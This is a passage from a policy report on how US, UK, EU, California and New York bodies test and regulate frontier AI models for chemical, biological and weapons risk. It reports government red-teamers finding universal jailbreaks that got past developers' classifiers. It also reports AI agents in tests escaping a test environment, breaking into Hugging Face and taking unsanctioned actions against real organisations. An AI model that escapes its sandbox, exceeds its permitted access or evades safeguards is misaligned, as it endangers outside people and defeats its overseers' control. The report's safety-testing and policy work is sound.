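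CAISI's main public contribution on chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The benchmark has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Model developers have not seen the questions, so they cannot train a model to do well on the test.

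Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. Like other benchmarks, DualChem does not measure uplift, but the results suggest that safeguards for ambiguous chemistry questions lag behind those for biology, where developers have concentrated their effort.

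### Findings that changed a company's safeguards

The best evidence that government testers reduce risk comes from two accounts that developers published on the same day in September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes early versions of its classifiers and several configurations of its models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The company also gave them design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores.

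Government testers used this access to develop a universal jailbreak that the classifiers did not detect. Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than blocking only that technique, because the finding exposed a class of weaknesses. The testers found other flaws before and after Anthropic released the models.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied prototypes and models without some of their safeguards, let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring programs, and turned off the system that would have banned the testers.

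UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them.

Both accounts come from companies that benefit from being seen to cooperate, and neither shows how much the safeguards would have improved without the institutes. The testers also had help that an attacker would lack, so some of the flaws they found might never have mattered. Still, both companies name specific changes that followed from specific findings, and few other ways of dividing these duties have as much evidence behind them.

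UK AISI's measurements also show progress. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological requests to one leading system, while developing a new one for another leading system released six months later took more than seven hours. But the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, found that most of the jailbreaks its outside testers reported made answers worse. The tests covered different systems and attacks, so both findings may be right, but a regulator should not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse.

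### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results, as NIST explained when CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek in 2025.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the value of a second opinion. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to be about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had fixed in advance, including some that DeepSeek could not have seen. However, the science questions were general, and none of the tests concerned weapons. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed its successor, Kimi K3, but only for hacking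 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published 22 days after the model's release, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models, and in more detail. The benchmark measures whether a model answers and how fully, not whether the answer is correct, so it is a better measure of a model's safeguards than of the danger it poses. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals.

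These reports help governments see what is freely available. They do less to reduce uplift than the private work with Anthropic and OpenAI, because the released copies cannot be fixed and the Chinese companies have no agreement with CAISI to fix the next version.

### The price of consent

Both institutes test American companies' unreleased models only with the companies' consent. A developer can withhold a model, delay access until shortly before launch or refuse to provide a version without safeguards. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and their own government, but neither institute has the legal power to stop the release. An executive order of June 2026 was meant to give the US government earlier access, but providing it remained formally voluntary.

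Voluntary testing may also miss the companies that most need it. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted experts for hours. It attributes the difference mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences, and found almost no link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. It did not say which companies did badly, so customers and legislators cannot put pressure on them, and careful companies get no public credit.

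Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of a weakness would help attackers. But UK AISI acknowledged in late 2025 that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and thought the public needed more. Judging by its list of posts, the results it published on named models in 2026 were still mostly about hacking. Two posts on chemical and biological risks, both from 26 October, concern specialised biological tools. An institute could publish each company's overall result without describing the attacks.

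The American centre has a more basic problem, which is a shortage of staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. By November the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer may have dozens of people working on a model that a handful of officials have to assess, so the centre depends on the company for explanations as well as access. Hiring outside evaluators, as the European Commission does, is one way round the shortage.

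CAISI also has two roles that can conflict. It tests models for dangers, and it is industry's main contact in a department that wants to advance American leadership in AI. The second role may make officials hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses an American company, though no published evidence shows that they have suppressed one.

Government testing also carries risks. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened its security. An institute that holds models without biological safeguards needs to protect them at least as well as their developer does.

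Defenders of the voluntary system reply that companies share more and act faster when they take part by choice. A company that feared a veto might hand over only the legal minimum and have its lawyers attend every meeting. Under the voluntary system, Anthropic let officials see its classifiers' scores and at times spoke to them daily. When CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

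Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute think tank, warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government able to block a release can demand other things in return. It might begin by asking for safeguards against weapons and later object to a model whose answers contradict federal policy. He says China's registration of algorithms began as a light requirement and turned into licensing. He would have companies share models with significant new abilities with the government a few weeks before release, but let the companies decide whether to release them.

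CAISI's independence is at risk even without a power to block releases. The White House drew the centre's staff closer while testing was still voluntary, and a narrow law could protect its independence better than an informal arrangement does. The law could require every frontier developer to provide a model and a reasonable period for testing, and companies could still choose to offer more, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Whether to add the power to block a release is a harder choice. It would give the testers' findings more weight, but might make companies less willing to help with the testing.

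Mandatory access would also make it more important for test results to be comparable across institutes. Two institutes can reach different conclusions about the same model because they configured it differently or asked different questions. The nonprofit NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to agree on a minimum standard for reporting biological tests.

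### A channel for warnings

Testing is of little use if the results never reach the people who could respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent channel for reporting such results. It is modelled on cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately and give it time to release a fix before they publish.

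O'Brien and colleagues propose a reporting system with three roles. Finders, such as developers or independent researchers, would report evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. A coordinator inside the US government would collect the reports and pass on the important ones. Defenders, the agencies and companies able to act on the danger, would then analyse it and respond before it becomes public. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to name the coordinator, and the president or Congress to decide which agency leads on each kind of risk, because no one is currently responsible for some of them.

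The analogy with software fits biology less well. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and protect everyone who installs the update, but society may need years to prepare a vaccine or a better way of detecting outbreaks. In one of the proposal's worked examples, an improved biological design tool gives real help with designing pathogens, and reports let the government follow the trend and build up countermeasures gradually. A warning that came only once the tool had this capability would be too late for much of that work.

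Vague definitions are another obstacle to reporting. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too loose. Companies that feared punishment for not reporting might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might stay quiet because they were unsure the law would protect them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make some of this reporting compulsory. CAISI would be an obvious coordinator, since it already deals with the developers and brings together specialists from across government, but it would need enough staff to tell urgent reports from routine ones.

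## The European Union: developers assess, the Commission checks

The American and British institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act requires developers to test and report, and lets a regulator demand access. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers companies anywhere in the world that offer their models on the EU market. Developers assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, checks their work through its AI Office.

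### Which models the Act covers

The duties that matter for CBRN weapons apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have large effects across the EU, for example on public health or security. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has up to 60 members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

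A computing threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't show what a model can do. A small model specialised in biology might pose more CBRN risk than a large one that mainly writes software, yet escape these duties because it is not general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for ESM3, a protein-design model, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They find the Act's wording ambiguous and argue that developers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

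Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Four duties and a voluntary code

The Act's main safety provision, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), gives developers four duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against cyberattack. The article does not mention CBRN weapons or say how much risk is acceptable.

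Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote at the Commission's request. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet the four duties. The code gives companies and the AI Office a shared starting point until a formal European standard exists, though following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

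Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

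A company that does not sign the Code still has all four duties. It must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance" instead of pointing to the Code. The Commission uses the Code as a guide when it judges these alternatives, which limits how much a company gains by refusing to sign.

### How a signatory handles CBRN risk

A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will manage risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. Before releasing a model, it must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

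CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory must consider when identifying risks, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes any model that significantly lowers the barriers for an attacker or significantly increases the possible damage, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its February risk analysis, and the Code makes such an omission harder to defend. But the Code treats CBRN as a single risk and lets the company choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so an assessment almost entirely about biology might still comply.

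To analyse a risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios. The Code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials as possible methods but requires none of them. The final estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

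Independent evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most methods. SecureBio had about 15 business days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report, though OpenAI may not have relied on that assessment to comply with the Code.

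The company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. To do this, it defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and explains how it uses them. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

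The developer therefore sets the acceptable level of risk. Suppose one company's biological tier starts when a model doubles a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon, and another's starts at a fivefold increase. If both companies' models triple that chance, the first company must take the steps its framework requires, while the second may release its model with its existing safeguards. Both could comply with the Code if they justify their tiers well enough.

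Even so, measurable tiers improve on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, which often used words like "severe". The Code also makes changes easier to see, because a signatory that rewrote a threshold, as Anthropic did for new weapons in May 2026, would have to explain the change to the AI Office. It would not need the Office's permission.

Developers must mitigate risks with safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. They can choose among measures such as filtering the training data, monitoring requests and restricting access to vetted users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that for open-weight models, the Code concentrates on precautions before release because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

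The rules on theft are more specific. A company must plan to protect its model against a group of about ten experienced hackers who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for insiders, who may include senior researchers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, so it may be narrower than the Code requires. A company does not have to secure a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

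### What the AI Office learns, and when

The company puts the results in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed and must compare the risk with and without safeguards. That comparison comes close to describing residual uplift, though the company may give it in words instead of numbers.

The Model Report would also fill the three gaps that Reed and colleagues found in every public report they examined in 2025. Developers have to supply at least five random samples from each relevant test, explain how they got the model to perform at its best, and say what would invalidate their conclusion. These details go to the AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

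A company must submit the report by the day it releases the model. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim report explaining why the risk is acceptable and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. Officials may therefore receive the full test results as late as three weeks after release, and the Code gives them no power to veto the release beforehand.

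After release, companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines the reasoning in them. A discovery like Anthropic's, that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months on the contractor platforms, could require an early update.

Incident reports have stricter deadlines, which depend on the harm. A company has 10 days to submit a first report after learning that its model was involved in a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's health and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model.

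These triggers do not suit CBRN misuse well, because the aim is to intervene before anyone is hurt. When Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, nobody had been harmed, so the refusal would probably not count as a serious incident. Under the Code, a near miss can be a reason for companies to update the Model Report, and they must mention patterns of near misses when they report a related incident. Neither rule clearly requires them to alert the authorities to a user who may be trying to build a weapon.

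### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows it to request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through its software interface, or request its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

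If such an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may tell the developer to add safeguards. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The developer can instead offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding.

These demands are formally requests, but the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

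A fine of this kind avoids the weaknesses of liability that Shavell identified. The Commission can fine a developer for a poor risk assessment even if no attack has happened, and victims do not have to prove that the model made a difference. Whether €600 million is enough to deter a company depends on what it would gain by releasing its model early.

### The first investigations concern hacking

The Commission began to use its powers within about two months. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests for information to developers of the world's most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the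 documents insufficient.

The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns hacking by AI agents, not CBRN weapons. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

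The cases could still affect CBRN rules because they raise the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over either incident, since both happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Code applies throughout a model's life.

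Developers often work for months with versions that have no biological safeguards. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might be unable to act when a company gives too many people access to such a version, or protects it badly, before the model is on the market. Thieves could still misuse a version stolen at that stage.

### Hiring specialists

The Commission needs expertise in designing tests to make much use of its power to test models, so it has hired outside specialists. In 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, split into six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, won the CBRN lot and announced the three-year contract in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

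| Organisation | Role in the consortium |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leads the work; research and red-teaming |
| SecureBio | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Threat modelling, as a subcontractor |
| Nemesys Insights | CBRN threats, as a subcontractor |
| Equistamp | Engineering of the tests, as a subcontractor |

The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how attackers might use AI and which thresholds matter. It will also develop tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new models and incidents. For biology, SecureBio will supply existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones where there are gaps (SecureBio, 2026). It will measure how well human experts do so that the AI Office can compare models' scores with theirs.

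In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools, some of which will stay private to the Commission. CAISI also used some private tests on DeepSeek's model.

The contract's €9 million is split into six lots averaging €1.5 million each, roughly what the laboratory trial in Cambridge cost. That can pay for threat models, benchmarks and red-teaming, but probably not for regular trials of how much AI helps people in a laboratory. Unless the Commission finds more money elsewhere, it will have to rely on developers or other governments for that evidence.

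### How independent the contractors are

Some members of the consortium also work with the companies that the Commission oversees. SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, and Nemesys Insights ran a CBRN trial with Amazon. Nothing suggests that this work has biased either of them, but both have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. A firm may hope for another contract, and a nonprofit that publishes a harsh assessment may lose early access to the next model.

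Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same conditions as members of the Scientific Panel, including independence from any developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the rule in Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), a panel member may not be a developer's employee or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. It is less clear whether these conditions cover a contractor that only writes threat models or builds tests for the AI Office.

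Barring every contractor that has ever worked with developers would exclude many of the people who know how to do these tests. SecureBio learned how to test frontier models partly by working with the companies that make them. The Commission could instead require contractors to disclose what they receive from developers, including access, and it could exclude them from decisions about their clients' models. AI Office staff could repeat a sample of the tests. Contractors that also work for developers would need to keep the Commission's secret questions from them.

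### What GovAI found missing

GovAI, one of the subcontractors, has published the most detailed criticism of how the system handles biological risks. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that current rules give developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate these risks and what they tell the AI Office. GovAI has a stake in the Office's success, but acting on its criticism would mean more work for the Office as well as for developers.

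It identifies three problems:

- Results are hard to compare, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.
- Most evaluations cover the standard public version of a model. Trusted access programmes get less consistent attention.
- The AI Office has limited insight into how developers monitor biological risks, pass on warnings and respond to them, both before and after release.

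Each problem has a precedent. OpenAI used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic gave exemptions to life sciences companies, and contractor platforms ran without classifiers.

The report makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. Developers should evaluate the risks of trusted access and set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release. They should report how well their safeguards work and resist misuse. They should also link each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format.

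GovAI says that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The standard format is the clearest example, since no company can impose one on its rivals. Reporting biological incidents probably needs the Office too, because someone has to decide which near misses developers should report and who should receive the reports. Developers could do most of the rest now without a new rule, including testing the version they give to vetted scientists and writing down what they will do when a model crosses a threshold.

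### Discretion and the case against fixed rules

Critics of the European system can point out that developers still make most of the important choices. Developers define the risk tiers, select the tests, usually choose the outside evaluators and decide whether the result is acceptable. A company under commercial pressure could make each choice in its own favour and still produce a report that looks complete. California and New York also rely on plans that developers write themselves.

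The usual reply is that detailed rules would quickly go out of date, and biological benchmarks support this. A few years ago, a legislature might reasonably have declared a model safe if it scored below human experts on virology questions. Most frontier models would now fail that test whether or not they help anyone in a laboratory, so it would be nearly useless for telling dangerous models from harmless ones. The Act's own computing threshold has a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. This is one reason the Commission needs the power to designate models below the threshold.

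This argument is stronger for choosing tests than for deciding how much risk to accept. New models can make a test obsolete within months, but they do not change how much risk the public will tolerate. Deciding what risk is acceptable is a political judgement, and a company has no better claim to make it than an elected government.

A limit on uplift is more practical than a legal limit on the probability of an attack, which would be hard to apply because nobody can estimate that probability precisely. The AI Office could publish common tiers of uplift, such as a given increase in beginners' success on a standard set of tasks, and revise them as the evidence improves. Its CBRN contractors are already helping it develop thresholds for its own evaluations. If the Office published those thresholds, a developer with a more lenient tier would have to explain the difference.

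## California and New York: developers must publish safety plans and follow them

California and New York leave more to the developer than the European Union does. Companies were already writing safety frameworks, and the two states' laws require the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

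### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The fines and most of the safety duties apply only to large developers.

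The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The routes to such harm that it names are expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from human control.

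This definition leaves out much CBRN misuse. A poisoning that harmed 20 people would fall below the threshold, and so might a series of such poisonings, since each is a separate incident. Anthropic expects attackers using chemical weapons to need many smaller attacks, so a company could probably neglect much of the chemical threat without breaking this law.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. This resembles the usual baseline for uplift, but it usefully prevents a developer from excusing a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

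### What a developer has to publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of assessed risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
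| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous internal channel | At all times |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights. An analysis for the California State Assembly said that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it uses none.

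The duty to comply makes a developer's safety plan enforceable, because breaking the plan violates the law. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

The duty to follow their published plans also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a precise safeguard can end up in court if it fails to follow through, but it can hardly break the kind of vague promise that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

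### Incidents and whistleblowers

In California, the CBRN part of the definition of a critical safety incident covers only harm that has already happened, so a dangerous request for help with a weapon does not count. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If someone stole a version with no biological safeguards, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until a person was hurt. Under the European code, by contrast, a company has five days to report the theft of a model.

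Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must not release them in response to public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

Whistleblowers might fill some of the gap, because they can warn the attorney general or a federal authority before anyone is harmed. The special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. If one of them shows that the company punished them partly because of the warning, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

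Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections. Employees who don't qualify can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Outside contractors appear to have less protection, though they may notice things that staff miss. At Anthropic, contractors were working on the platforms where the biological classifiers had been off for eleven months.

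### A fine of up to $1 million

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A large company could face a European fine hundreds of times higher. If a promised safeguard costs $20 million and the only consequence of omitting it is one fine, breaking the promise is cheaper. Several violations would bring a larger total penalty, and a lawsuit would damage the company's reputation, which may deter it more than the fines. As in Europe, a company can be fined even if no attack has taken place.

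### When a model crosses the company's own threshold

If a large developer's tests show that a new model has crossed the company's biological threshold, the company does not have to tell the state that day, because nobody has been harmed. If its staff are already using the model, its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services must cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summary can leave out what a malicious customer might do after release.

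The company then has to follow its framework. If the framework requires stronger classifiers before release, releasing the model without them is a violation. But the company may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require it to get approval before acting on the change, and apparently does not even require it to publish the change first.

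By the day of release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under the framework. It may redact details that would help an attacker, provided it explains the redaction as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. Omitting that the model had crossed the threshold would be risky, because it might make the summary misleading.

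SB 53 gives no state official the power to lower the threshold, test the model, choose the safeguards or delay the release. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but by then the model may have been on the market for months. If the company never releases it, the public may never hear of the result. The law does not count giving a model to outsiders as a release if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. That exemption might well cover platforms like Anthropic's contractor service.

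In a similar case, Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. OpenAI set the threshold, announced the result and decided on the pause.

### Where New York differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that replaced much of it with text from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version uses California's test for which models it covers instead of an earlier test based on training cost.

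New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, at 72 hours according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026). Both states define an incident the same way, so New York will get faster reports of the same rare events.

A bigger difference is that New York will have a new office that can add detail by making rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also enforce the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers will have to file disclosures as well as publish their frameworks. The office could perhaps ask for comparable information about biological tests, which California's statute does not require, but the Act, as lawyers have summarised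 it, does not let the office approve releases.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think AI laws should regulate whole firms, as financial regulation does. They object to laws that apply only when a model's training uses more than a certain amount of computing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because its developer had trained it to reason before answering. Its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California considered that year.

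The amount of training is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that basing the law on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

More fundamentally, they argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. In one of their examples, a company has a powerful autonomous model with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might be. Poor vetting of staff and careless handling of research secrets are also dangers that do not come from any single model.

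Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. These companies might have to disclose any major new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model. Firms might split themselves up to stay under the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts know how to handle such tricks and that there are few frontier companies to watch.

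They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend too little to be covered by the rules. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They still think rules for the largest companies would be necessary, and they also favor heavy investment in protecting society against misuse.

This objection is strong for CBRN weapons, since an attacker needs only one adequate model and can choose the least protected. A threshold based on spending or computing would miss a small company with a specialised biological model. Regulating companies is better suited to problems inside large developers, such as a service that nobody remembered to protect.

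SB 53 combines the two approaches. It applies to developers that train a large enough model, and it places heavier duties on those with higher revenue. Some of those duties concern the whole company, such as internal governance, but the framework has to cover only frontier models, so it could leave out the weaker model in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

### The record so far

The public can see the published frameworks and transparency reports, but not the summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

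The first prominent accusation came in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading, saying the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A vague biological threshold could lead to a similar dispute.

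An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that one of the summer's hacking incidents, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish without the facts a report should supply. California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, all use this definition of an incident.

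Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced biological or hacking abilities, or failures of safety and security, before anyone is hurt. They also want more detailed reports, since current laws require little more than a date and a brief description. Such a rule could have covered the missing classifiers at Anthropic.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the reporting rule. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A state can therefore obtain a company's records after a publicly known incident, but California would have had less reason to ask for them if OpenAI had kept quiet.

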